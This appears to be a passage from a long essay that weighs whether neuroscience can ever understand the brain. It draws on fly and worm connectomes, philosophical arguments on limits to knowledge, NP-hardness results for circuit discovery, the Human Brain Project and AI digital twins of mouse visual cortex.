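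Not every such idea has been fully tested. The connectome also revealed a previously unknown visual neuron, LT52, and its wiring suggested that it stops a fly from steering towards its own leg while grooming. Recordings show that LT52 responds strongly to the fly's own movements, which fits this idea. To settle the question, researchers would need to switch LT52 off and see whether grooming flies start to turn towards their legs, which Kyllmann and Keesey list as work still to be done.

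Some researchers have gone further and modeled large parts of the fly's brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model in which every neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used the neurotransmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding.

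Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a different method to model the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They fixed the model's connections to match the connectome, then trained it to detect motion, letting the training set the properties of its neurons and the strength of its synapses. The activity of the model's neurons came to resemble recordings from many earlier experiments on flies. The task supplied information that the wiring lacked, much as Krakauer and colleagues would have hoped. The method worked because researchers already had good reason to think that these neurons detect motion.

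Wiring predicts much more in the fly than in the worm, probably in part because the tests were different. Randi and colleagues' simulation had to predict the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, whatever those neurons did. Shiu and colleagues' most successful predictions were about which neurons take part in a simple reaction to sugar. A model can identify many of these neurons correctly even if it is wrong about how strongly each one fires.

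For the same reason, these successes fall well short of a whole brain emulation, which would have to reproduce how a particular fly's brain functions. Kyllmann and Keesey call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. The number of synapses in a connection doesn't directly give its strength. A wiring diagram describes one fly at one moment, and it doesn't show how easily each neuron fires, what neuromodulators are present or how the connections change as the animal learns. *In Silico* (2021) raises similar concerns about plans to map a whole mouse brain.

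Connecting a brain model to a simulated body would make a more impressive demonstration but not necessarily a better test of the model. Programmers can train a controller that contains none of a fly's wiring to make a virtual fly walk realistically, so lifelike walking is weak evidence that a brain model is right. Predicting what happens when an experimenter silences a neuron that nobody has studied, or how one fly differs from another, would be more convincing. Padamsey's worry about unwieldy models would still apply. Marder shares it, and warns that models that try to copy every detail of a brain are also wrong, because each added detail brings more guesses.

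### What would it mean to understand New York?

Jeff Lichtman, who compared the brain to New York, maps brain tissue. He told Nautilus that we normally say we understand something when we can hold it in our heads and explain it in words. But words come one after another, while events in a brain happen at the same time. He would rather describe the brain first, as genome researchers describe DNA, and draw hypotheses from the description. He still thinks that anyone who wants to relate neurons to behaviour has "gotta have the wiring diagram".

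The fly evidence supports him on this, because the wiring led researchers to the three kinds of Dm3 and what they do. But Guitchounts, who interviewed him, objected that choosing which details to leave out of a description already takes some understanding. The chip study supports his objection, since Jonas and Kording had a complete description of the chip and none of their analyses identified the adding circuit.

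More data can help, as it did when Randi and colleagues found signals that the worm's wiring diagram had missed. But in the chip, the ganglion and the fly, the measurements explained most when people also had some idea of what the parts were for. Many of the worm's neurons are still poorly understood, partly because nobody has any idea what they are for. Collecting the rest of the data on the human brain would therefore help to explain it, but people would still need to work out what its parts are for.

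Lichtman is probably right that no one will ever "get" a brain or a city as a whole. But engineers understand the chip even though nobody can keep track of its 3,510 transistors at once, because its designers arranged them into units, such as adding circuits, that engineers can think about without considering each transistor. The brain wasn't designed, so it may not divide into such convenient units. The lobster's stomach ganglion wasn't designed either, but its rhythm can be explained briefly. A pacemaker silences two groups of neurons, and one group recovers faster than the other.

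## Are there limits in principle on what people can know about the brain?

Some writers think neuroscientists would face limits that no amount of time could remove, even though they might eventually fill the gaps in their measurements and work out what the brain's parts are for. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, the neuroscientist Mark Humphries argues that people can truly understand the brain only if there is a finite amount to know about it, they can physically get at that knowledge, and they can grasp it once they have it. He gives reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

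He also points out that three conditions can each be likely, yet unlikely to all hold. If each has a probability of 0.79, the probability of all three is 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.49. Neuroscience would then be slightly more likely than not to end without a full understanding of the brain.

The 0.79 is an illustration, not an estimate. It is close to the largest value that gives an answer below 0.5. With 0.8 the answer is 0.51, and with 0.95 it is 0.86.

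Multiplying the three numbers is also correct only if the conditions are independent. Otherwise the second number has to be the probability that people can obtain the knowledge given that it is finite, and the third the probability that they can grasp it given that it is finite and they have it. These could be much higher than 0.79. For example, if the brain turned out to be highly compressible, there would be less to find out, measure and hold in mind, so the conditions would tend to be true together. If each condition has a 0.79 chance of being true on its own, the chance that all three are true could be anything from 0.37 (if no two ever fail together) to 0.79 (if they always fail together). So the case for pessimism depends on Humphries's reasons for doubting each condition.

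Even Humphries is hopeful about working understanding. He thinks neuroscientists may one day predict the brain's behavior well enough to repair any malfunction. He also thinks the recent history of artificial intelligence shows that prediction can advance far beyond understanding.

### Will neuroscientists run out of questions?

Humphries's reason for thinking that knowledge might be infinite comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch calls an explanation good if its details are hard to change without spoiling its predictions. People who attributed the seasons to gods had a bad explanation, because they could have swapped one god for another and still predicted four seasons. The tilt of the Earth is a good explanation, because without the tilt there would be no seasons, and no reason for Australia to have summer during Europe's winter. But a good explanation always raises the question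 of why its details are that way. An ultimate explanation would either be easy to vary, and therefore bad, or leave people wondering why it was true instead of another explanation. Deutsch concludes that people will never run out of problems to solve.

He may be right about science as a whole, but the new problems need not be about the brain. Astronomers have to study the early solar system to learn why the Earth is tilted, but they can explain why Norway is dark in December without knowing what caused the tilt. Similarly, a person who keeps asking why neurons fire will soon be asking about proteins, then chemistry, and eventually electrons. Martin Munz's argument from endless questions had a similar weakness, since it applied to pebbles as much as to brains.

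Infinitely many facts can follow from a short set of rules. There are infinitely many multiplication problems, but a child can learn one method that solves them all. A finite account that answers the questions people care about would be enough for a working understanding of the brain.

### Could light reach every neuron?

Humphries compares the limits on measuring the brain to a limit in cosmology. We cannot observe some parts of the universe because their light has not had time to reach us since the Big Bang. For the brain, he asks us to suppose that a full account of how neurons cause behaviour required recording from a large fraction of a person's neurons while stimulating another large, overlapping set, and that only light could do this precisely enough.

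Brain tissue scatters light. If half of the remaining unscattered light were scattered in every tenth of a millimetre, about one photon in a thousand would travel a millimetre without being scattered, and only one in 10³⁰ would travel a centimetre. Some parts of the human brain are several centimetres deep. Using more light would heat the tissue, which can make neurons fire or stop them from firing. Moving lenses closer to the deep neurons would destroy many of the cells above them.

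If both suppositions are true, this could be a permanent obstacle, but neither is well established. Researchers worked out what a fruit fly's Dm3 neurons do without controlling most of its brain at once. They can also combine partial recordings from many animals, although Marder's work on crabs shows that an average may not describe any individual animal. And someone may find a way to record from deep neurons without light. This limit depends partly on which instruments people invent, unlike the limit on what astronomers can see, which follows from the speed of light.

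### Do neuroscientists study the brain or a simpler version of it?

In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists know the brain only through simplifications of it. Better instruments would not remove this limit. The brain has an enormous number of different parts, it keeps changing, and it has order at so many scales that no single scale is the right one to study. Neuroscientists simplify it by describing it mathematically, reducing it to simple components, or comparing it to something more familiar, such as a computer. They also simplify the brain they are studying, for instance by holding an animal still and controlling everything it sees.

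Chirimuuta concludes that the neat relationships neuroscientists find in the brain are partly a product of how they study it. She calls her view haptic realism, after the sense of touch, because scientists learn about the brain by handling it, as people learn the shape of an object by pressing and turning it.

One of Chirimuuta's examples is the "simple cell", a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to a line or edge at a particular angle and place. Burnston (2024) explains in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* that critics complained that researchers had discovered these cells mainly in animals that were anaesthetised or not behaving normally. A cell that looks simple in an anaesthetised cat may respond in more complicated ways when the cat is awake and moving. Chirimuuta thinks the simple cell is a useful pattern that scientists arrived at by working with brains in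 a laboratory, but that its usefulness doesn't show that such a category exists in nature.

She thinks there are limits to what neuroscientists can claim to know, because most of their results about cognition strictly hold only under laboratory conditions. If physicists had studied only objects falling in a vacuum, she says, their results wouldn't help anyone understand how things float and glide through the air. But she calls this the worst case, and doesn't think neuroscience is quite that badly off.

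Marder's crabs again provide some support, since tests at one comfortable temperature couldn't reveal which animals would fail in the heat. But physicists eventually added air to their theories, and engineers now design gliders. Some findings in neuroscience also work outside the laboratory, since doctors use electrical stimulation to reduce tremor in patients' daily lives.

Haueis (2026) summarises several other objections from philosophers in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*. Zoe Drayson argues that a theory can be as convoluted and irregular as the brain itself and still be true. If she is right, the brain's complexity may show that current theories are too simple, but not that no theory could describe it. She also thinks Chirimuuta conflates how scientists acquire knowledge with whether it is correct. Researchers may choose experiments to suit their practical aims and still get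 results that are true of the brain regardless of those aims. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues see a tension between holding that researchers interact with real neurons and treating neurons as patterns that researchers have constructed.

Burnston admires Chirimuuta's book but thinks it makes scientific ideas look too fixed. In the late nineteenth century, many neuroscientists tried to explain the whole brain as a set of reflexes like the knee jerk. Chirimuuta presents this as a simplification that was replaced by the comparison with computers, but Burnston notes that a version of the reflex survives in modern theories of learning. He also objects that people can look for mechanisms in the brain without assuming that its parts never change. And he finds her inconsistent when she states flatly that the brain could not be a computer, since on her own view this claim must also come from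 a simplified perspective.

Chirimuuta's argument is much stronger against complete understanding than against working understanding, because a simplification always leaves something unspecified. According to Burnston, she even suggests that scientists might count successful prediction as understanding when their models are too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Can a brain understand itself?

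Humphries notes that neuroscience is the only field in which researchers study the same organ they use to understand it. People who worry that this limits what we can know often quote a saying attributed to the physicist Emerson Pugh: if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it.

The saying assumes, without giving a reason, that a brain is always too complex to understand itself. But an explanation can be simpler than the thing it explains. Someone who understands how Hopfield's network of four neurons recovers a memory also understands how a network of four million does it, because both follow the same rule.

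A more precise version of the argument is that no system can fully describe itself. In one sense this is true. Three on/off switches have eight possible combinations, but two have only four, so two of the three can't record the state of all three. Similarly, no part of a brain can have a different state for every state of the whole brain. In 1995 Thomas Breuer proved more generally that observers can't use measurement to distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. So nobody could know the exact state of their own entire brain.

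But describing how a system is built is different from recording its exact state, and some systems can do the first for themselves. Programmers have written programs that print their own complete code. The trick works in English too. Consider this instruction:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction that includes quoted text can be written so that anyone who follows it will print the whole instruction, including the quotation. This works because the same words are used once as an order and once as text to copy. Similarly, if the design of the brain is compressible enough, it is logically possible for a brain to hold a description of that design.

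Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 doesn't show that the mind cannot understand itself, though people sometimes cite it for that. Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be listed by a mechanical procedure, then there are statements about whole numbers that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove. This limits what follows from a fixed set of axioms, but neuroscientists don't derive their theories from one, and they can always run another experiment. An unprovable statement about numbers also need not leave anything about memory or vision unexplained.

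Prediction has a related limit. Suppose a scientist tells Anna, who likes to prove people wrong, that she is about to choose tea. She will choose coffee, so nobody can be sure of predicting her correctly while also telling her the prediction. Alan Turing used the same kind of trick in 1936 to prove that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running. But the scientist could seal the prediction in an envelope instead of telling Anna, so this isn't a limit on how well the scientist can understand her.

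Neuroscientists mostly study brains other than their own, just as an eye surgeon uses her own eyes to examine a patient's. Researchers also work in groups and rely on tools. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, point out that no scientist could model the climate without mathematics and computers, and that physicists probably understand every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson only as a group.

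This reply doesn't guarantee that people could understand the result. Zahid Padamsey's simulation of every atom in a brain would still baffle everyone. But it would equally baffle an alien with a completely different kind of brain, so the difficulty doesn't come from a brain studying itself.

### When there is no shortcut

Sometimes the only way to find out what a system will do is to work through every step. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. A clock, by contrast, can be predicted without following every step. Dividing a million by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so in a million hours the hour hand will be four hours ahead of where it is now.

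Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is a pattern called Rule 30, which anyone can draw on squared paper. It starts with a row of white squares that has one black square in the middle. In each row after that, a square's colour depends on the square directly above it and that square's left and right neighbours. If the left neighbour is black, the new square is black only when the other two are white. If the left neighbour is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. The middle column, read down from the first black square, runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram suspected that nobody could find the colour of the millionth square in that column without doing at least a million steps of work, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

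Rule 30 is nonetheless easy to understand in other ways. Its whole mechanism can be described in two sentences, and some predictions about it are easy. The pattern grows by one square on each side in every row, so the millionth row will be 1,999,999 squares wide. Irreducibility limits predictions of detail, much as chaos does for the weather, but people can still know an irreducible system's mechanism and predict its broader features.

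If the brain were irreducible, nobody could work out what a person will be thinking next Tuesday without simulating every moment until then. Neuroscientists might still explain how people remember, see and decide. But nobody has proved that the brain is irreducible, and we can predict some of its behaviour without simulating any neurons. For example, we can predict that someone who has been awake for three days will fall asleep.

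### The search for the smallest circuit

Some explanations of a system may take too long to find, even when people have full access to it. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagined an experimenter who has an animal's complete connectome, can record from every neuron, and can silence or stimulate any set of them. The experimenter wants to know which neurons are responsible for a behaviour, such as responding to a smell.

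Suppose an animal responds if neurons 1 and 2 are both working, or if neurons 3, 4 and 5 are all working. Silencing any single neuron makes no difference, because the other group can still produce the response. An experimenter who tested the neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. Testing pairs would show that silencing 1 and 3 together stops the response. The experimenter would need more tests to find that neurons 1 and 2 are the smallest circuit that can produce it.

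Five neurons form 32 possible sets, and each extra neuron doubles the number. That alone doesn't make the search hard, since a satnav finds the shortest route across a country without trying every route. But Ramaswamy showed that finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for hundreds of well-known problems that people have tried to solve quickly for decades without success. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, every procedure for finding the smallest circuit will need an exponentially growing number of experiments for some circuits, even if the experimenter has a perfect simulation to work with.

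An animal's lifespan limits how many experiments anyone can run on it. Ramaswamy observes that most of the animals he considered have more neurons than seconds to live. A person who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds and roughly 86 billion neurons, so testing one neuron every second for life would not cover them all.

Artificial neural networks have the same problem, even though researchers can see every connection in them and test them as often as they like. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, for networks made of layers of simple units, it is NP-hard to find a small circuit that reproduces the network's answer to even one input. The problem isn't easy even if the network has few layers or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size. Finding a circuit that works for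 every input is harder still. This partly explains why a circuit that matches a network on a set of test examples may fail on others.

In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reached a similar conclusion about trying to understand thinking by studying the parts that carry it out. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* warns that artificial networks may not be the shortcut to theories of the mind that many researchers hope for.

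These results concern the worst case. Some circuits must be hard to analyse, but actual brains may not contain them, so the results don't show that anyone's brain is impossible to understand. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is also NP-hard, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest trip through 85,900 points from the design of a computer chip. The brain also has structure that could make its circuits easier to analyse, such as types of neuron that repeat many times.

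Ramaswamy accepts that his proof concerns the worst case, but this doesn't reassure him. The hard circuits in the proof look rather simple, and he expects circuits that do more complicated things to be at least as hard. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes them easy to analyse, but they think the evidence so far is against it. That evidence is about artificial networks, and evolution may have given brains a different structure.

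Researchers can also look for a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which is an easier goal. Such a circuit can produce the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though others may be unnecessary. In a network of eight neurons, an experimenter could first leave only neurons 1 to 4 active. If the behaviour survives, the next test leaves only neurons 1 and 2 active. If the behaviour then stops, the last test leaves only neurons 1 to 3 active. If the behaviour returns, these three are enough, and removing neuron 3 would stop it. Each test halves the number of neurons that could be the essential one, so eight neurons take three tests. Ramaswamy estimates that a brain with a hundred billion neurons would take about 40.

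Language model researchers also use approximations. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization (2025)* avoids part of the problem by scoring every connection instead of deciding whether each one is in the circuit.

A good explanation of a behavior doesn't have to identify the smallest circuit that could produce it. For example, biologists can explain the rhythm of a lobster's stomach without proving that no smaller set of neurons could generate it.

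### Could the answer be beyond human minds?

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people will never understand consciousness. Humphries compares this to an armadillo's inability to understand mathematics. McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that thing. According to Boudry and colleagues, he thinks that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding laws for how the elements combine, and that this method can't capture how conscious states arise from the parts of the brain. He doesn't claim that consciousness is supernatural, or even that it is especially complicated.

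The psychologist Steven Pinker has given an evolutionary reason why there might be limits to what people can know about the brain. Natural selection shaped human brains to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, so there is no guarantee that those brains can understand everything.

Boudry and colleagues reply that McGinn confuses being unable to find the right theory with being unable to imagine what it describes. They give the example of a tesseract, a cube in four dimensions. Nobody can picture one, but we can work out that it has 16 corners. Moving a square through a third dimension makes a cube and doubles the corners from 4 to 8, and moving the cube through a fourth dimension doubles them again. Similarly, quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments extremely accurately, although even experts find it hard to make sense of. McGinn says his head spins when he thinks about the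 mind and the brain. That may mean the right theory would be hard to imagine, but it is weak evidence that nobody could find it.

Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space, because humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. They would have been wrong. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people developed mathematics, built instruments and pooled what they learned. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that any limits of science would make progress slower and more expensive but never force it to stop.

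The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The Limits of (Neuro)science*, also appeals to history. Three centuries ago nobody knew why the sun shone, and people might easily have concluded that nobody ever would. Later, many people wrongly believed that physics and chemistry could not explain living things.

History gives some reason for optimism, but it is a biased guide because a list of solved mysteries can't include any that people are unable to solve. Boudry and colleagues also ask McGinn to do something almost impossible, which is to show that no combination of people and tools, including tools not yet invented, would bring us closer to understanding consciousness. His failure to show this doesn't make him wrong, and they accept that some theories may remain beyond everyone's comprehension. But they do establish that he has no good grounds for being so confident.

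### Explaining behaviour and explaining experience

The other philosophical argument Humphries uses comes from Thomas Nagel and, like McGinn's, is about consciousness. Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by sonar, and argued that people can't know. Humphries takes this to mean that we can't produce an objective account of conscious experience, because we can never know exactly what we are trying to describe.

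Even if Nagel is right, people can find out how bats use sonar. Biologists can measure a bat's calls, trace how its ears and brain process the echoes, and explain how it turns towards a moth, all without knowing what any of this feels like to the bat.

Neuroscientists might one day explain how a burn sends signals up the arm, makes the hand pull away, captures attention, leaves a memory and causes someone to say "that hurts". The philosopher David Chalmers calls such questions "easy problems", although they may take centuries to solve. His "hard problem" is why the burn feels like anything at all. Nagel and McGinn give reasons to doubt that people can solve the hard problem, but not to doubt that they can explain memory, language or decision-making. Humphries's doubt that people could grasp a full account of the brain is therefore much weaker if the account only has to cover behaviour and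 cognition.

The two kinds of problem may not be completely separate, because talking about consciousness is a kind of behaviour. A full account of human behaviour would have to explain why people say they are in pain, and why some argue that consciousness will never be explained. Some philosophers think such an account would leave nothing more to explain, while others would reply that it still left out the feeling of pain.

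## Why do some expect neuroscience to explain the brain in the end?

Nobody has proved that the brain can't be understood, and optimists also give reasons to think that neuroscientists will succeed. Some point to hard problems that scientists have already solved, including a few about nervous systems. Others expect computer simulations to show how the brain works, or artificial intelligence to find patterns that people would miss. Some also hope that the rules by which brains grow and learn are far simpler than the brains they produce.

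### What does the record of science show?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that many things that seemed impossible turned out to be possible. They cite research on insect flight. Calculations based on the fixed wings of aeroplanes suggested that insects shouldn't get enough lift to fly. Researchers later measured the forces on large flapping models of insect wings and found that a swirl of air along the front edge supplies much of the missing lift.

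Solved mysteries are a biased sample, so the fact that scientists explained insect flight is weak evidence that they will explain the brain. It is more useful to look at what neuroscientists have already explained and ask whether the remaining problems are similar.

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how an axon carries a pulse of electricity. They used a squid axon up to a millimetre wide, which is big enough to hold a wire. They held the voltage across its membrane at a chosen value, measured the current, and changed the salts in the surrounding water to separate the sodium current from the potassium current. Their equation for the voltage is

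C dV/dt = I − gₙₐm³h(V − Eₙₐ) − gₖn⁴(V − Eₖ) − gₗ(V − Eₗ)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is how much charge the membrane stores per volt, and I is any current the experimenter adds. The last three terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a small steady leak. Each g is the highest conductance that pathway can have, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The values m, h and n change with the voltage and can be read as the fractions of three kinds of gate that are open. Sodium passes only where three m gates and one h gate are open, and potassium only where four n gates are open.

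At rest, most of the m gates are shut. A small rise in voltage opens some of them, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further, which opens more m gates. If m rises from 0.1 to 0.9, m³ rises from 0.001 to 0.729, which helps explain why the pulse rises so suddenly. The slower h gates then close, the n gates open, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the numbers in their equations to fit measurements at fixed voltages. They then used the equations to calculate how fast a pulse would travel along the axon, which they had not fitted. They calculated 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2. They did this before anyone had seen an ion channel, a protein that lets sodium or potassium through the membrane.

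Biologists have since successfully used equations of the same form for many other neurons, with different mixtures of channels. The approach has worked less well for circuits. The 20 million simulated versions of the lobster's stomach circuit show how much can still vary when researchers have equations for every neuron in it. The equations also don't explain what a pulse means to the animal, only how it travels.

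### A compass in the fly's brain

A later success comes closer to explaining thought. In 1984 James Ranck reported that some neurons in a rat's brain fire only when the rat's head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is. These cells keep working in the dark, so they can't depend only on what the rat sees.

In the 1990s William Skaggs, Kechen Zhang and other theorists proposed a circuit that could do this. A simple version has eight neurons in a ring, each representing a direction 45° from the next. Each neuron excites its close neighbours and inhibits those further away. Activity settles into a single bump on the ring and stays there, which gives the animal a memory of its heading. When the animal turns, other neurons become active and push the bump round in the same direction, so a turn of 90° moves it two places.

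In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found such a bump in the fruit fly, in neurons that are physically arranged in a ring. It moved around the ring as the fly turned, and it persisted in darkness. Two years later, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate neurons elsewhere on the ring. The original bump disappeared and the new one remained, as expected if the circuit allows only one bump at a time. Other researchers found the neurons that shift the bump when the fly turns. In mice, Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2019 that the joint activity of head-direction cells also follows a ring, although the cells aren't arranged in one.

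The ring circuit meets most of the standards that neuroscientists have proposed for understanding. People can describe it in a few sentences, predict its behavior, intervene in it successfully and build a working version in software. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that nobody can explain how a brain represents anything.

But heading is unusually easy to represent. It is a single number that changes only when the animal turns, and theorists could say exactly what the circuit had to do before they knew how it worked. Nobody can yet say exactly what a circuit must do to understand a joke. The ring gives good reason to expect that neuroscience will explain how brains track other simple quantities, but weaker reason to expect that it will explain language.

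### Markram's ten-year forecast

Some neuroscientists hoped to simulate the whole brain instead of solving it one circuit at a time. On 22 July 2009 Henry Markram, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told a conference in Oxford that he would simulate the human brain in a computer. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to The Atlantic's *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). He already led the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005. In the talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram said his team had spent four years on a proof of concept in a small part of the rodent brain.

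Markram's descriptions of the goal varied. The maker of the film *In Silico* writes in Scientific American that Markram told him a full simulation would "have a consciousness" and speak languages. But Markram told the journalist Ed Yong (2019) that he had never meant the simulation to do very much. He wanted scientists to use it to test hypotheses without experimenting on animals.

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Yong that even this more modest aim was circular, because researchers would need very advanced ideas about the brain before they could build the simulation. Joel Frohlich, then a doctoral student in neuroscience, made a similar point in The Creativity Post's *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2018). A computer can draw the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate pattern, because a programmer can give it the one short rule that produces it, but nobody has the complete rules for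 a brain.

A 2009 dispute showed how little modellers agreed on what those rules should include. Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a brain the size of a cat's. Markram called this a "hoax", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, because Modha's neurons were far too simple. John Horgan replied in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that Markram's own model was no closer to a working brain. Neither simulation had senses or a way to control movement, and both produced activity like that of a sleeping brain or one having a seizure.

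Lindsay's objection is right about a simulation of the whole human brain, but it does not hold for every simulation. Shiu and colleagues' crude model of the fly's brain made useful predictions, and so do climate models that only approximate clouds. A simulation can be useful before anyone fully understands the system, if researchers use it to answer a specific question and can check the answer.

### What the big simulation projects delivered

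The European Union made the Human Brain Project one of its flagship research programmes in 2013, with Markram as its director. The project promised tools and data as well as a simulation. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project received €607 million of a promised €1 billion, including €406 million from the EU.

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and several hundred eventually did. After independent experts reviewed the project, its board replaced the committee in 2015. The experts recommended restoring the research on cognition and choosing a smaller number of concrete goals that the project could reach in time.

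When the project ended in 2023, it had not simulated a human brain. It had produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, including six previously unknown areas at the front of the brain. It had mapped part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Another team built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures begin, and recruited 356 people in France for a trial. All this is now part of EBRAINS, an online collection of data and software that other researchers can use.

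Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, judged the project a success, mainly because of EBRAINS and the collaborations it created. But Yves Frégnac, who was a member of the project, told *Scientific American*, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the protest letter, thinks ten years should have produced a conceptual breakthrough. These verdicts are compatible, since even Pipa and colleagues say that the brain is still not fully understood and that research connecting its microscopic parts with behaviour is at an early stage.

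Blue Brain ended a year later. The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the mission as a model of a mouse brain, with simplified versions of the less familiar regions. The project's *Press Resources* lists 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses modelled. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. The model represents average tissue instead of a particular mouse, so Marder's warning about averages applies to it. An independent foundation took over from 2025 and offers researchers virtual laboratories for building and testing such models.

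Markram's badly wrong forecast is a good reason to distrust confident dates for simulating a brain, but it is weaker evidence against simulation as a method. The French neuroscientist David Hansel complained that the Human Brain Project never had a list of reasonable questions to answer, because its goal was simply "to understand the brain". Researchers learned more from the simulations of flies and lobsters, which cost far less and each began with such a question.

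The maker of *In Silico* questions how software could capture the random errors in living things, from mutations to signals that fail at a synapse. Programmers can add random numbers to a simulation and run it many times, as weather forecasters do with slightly different starting conditions. This could show how often a certain kind of brain has seizures, though not what one person will think next.

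### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick called it impossible to map the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and record how all its neurons fire. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

Researchers recorded about 76,000 neurons in one mouse while it watched film clips and moving patterns. They then cut the part of its brain containing those neurons into nearly 28,000 slices, each 40 millionths of a millimetre thick. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, and five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. Software used the photographs to trace more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. People checked small samples and found that the software had detected 89% of the synapses, and that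 96% of those it marked were real.

The map is still far from exact, because the software makes many mistakes with long, thin axons. In the version that Bae and colleagues describe, people had corrected the axons of only 1,433 neurons, and not always along their full length. A proofreader can make about 500 such corrections a week, and one axon may need between 100 and 1,000. If the average were 500, one person would take about 1,600 years to correct the axons of the 84,000 neurons that the team has separated from one another. Better software could greatly speed up this research.

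Artificial intelligence can also look for patterns in the recordings. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built a digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex, an artificial neural network that receives a video and predicts how each recorded neuron will respond. One part uses the position of the mouse's eye to estimate what the mouse could see. Another accounts for how fast the mouse is running and how wide its pupils are. The largest part, called the core, picks out features of the video, and the last part combines these features into a prediction for each neuron.

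The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then left it unchanged and fitted only the smaller parts to each new mouse. If mice see in similar ways, the core should already contain most of what the model needs.

Neurons respond a little differently each time a mouse sees the same clip, so even a perfect model couldn't match every recording. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the correlation between predicted and real activity by an estimate of the highest correlation any model could achieve. For example, if the highest possible correlation for a neuron is 0.5 and the twin reaches 0.35, the twin's score is 0.7.

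With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse brought the median neuron's score above 0.65. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour. The twin also predicted responses to types of image it wasn't trained on. On drifting striped patches, it passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video, while the single-mouse networks again needed more than an hour. Among neurons that responded strongly to lines at one angle, the twin's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4° of the real one.

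Squaring the score of 0.65 gives 0.42, so the twin accounts for less than half of the predictable variation in such a neuron's activity. The twin also has an easier task than the zebrafish models, because it receives the video and the mouse's movements as it goes along, whereas they had to forecast from earlier activity. In the optimists' favour, though, the twin clearly benefited from recordings of other mice, whereas the zebrafish model didn't improve when given data from other fish.

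### Can an unreadable model explain anything?

The twin can predict, but it fails Zahid Padamsey's test of understanding, because nobody can read its many numbers and say how a mouse sees. It is useful for explanation because researchers can run experiments on it. A mouse loses interest after an hour or two, and the mouse in the wiring study is dead, but researchers can show videos to its twin indefinitely.

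*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes one such experiment, on neurons that respond to a small patch of the scene. One part of the patch must contain a fixed pattern, and the other can vary. To find out which variations each neuron still responds to, the researchers put 10,000 different fragments of photographs into the variable part and used a model to predict the neuron's responses, because nobody could show a mouse that many images for every neuron. The result is a description of the neuron that people can understand, even though the model used to find it is opaque.

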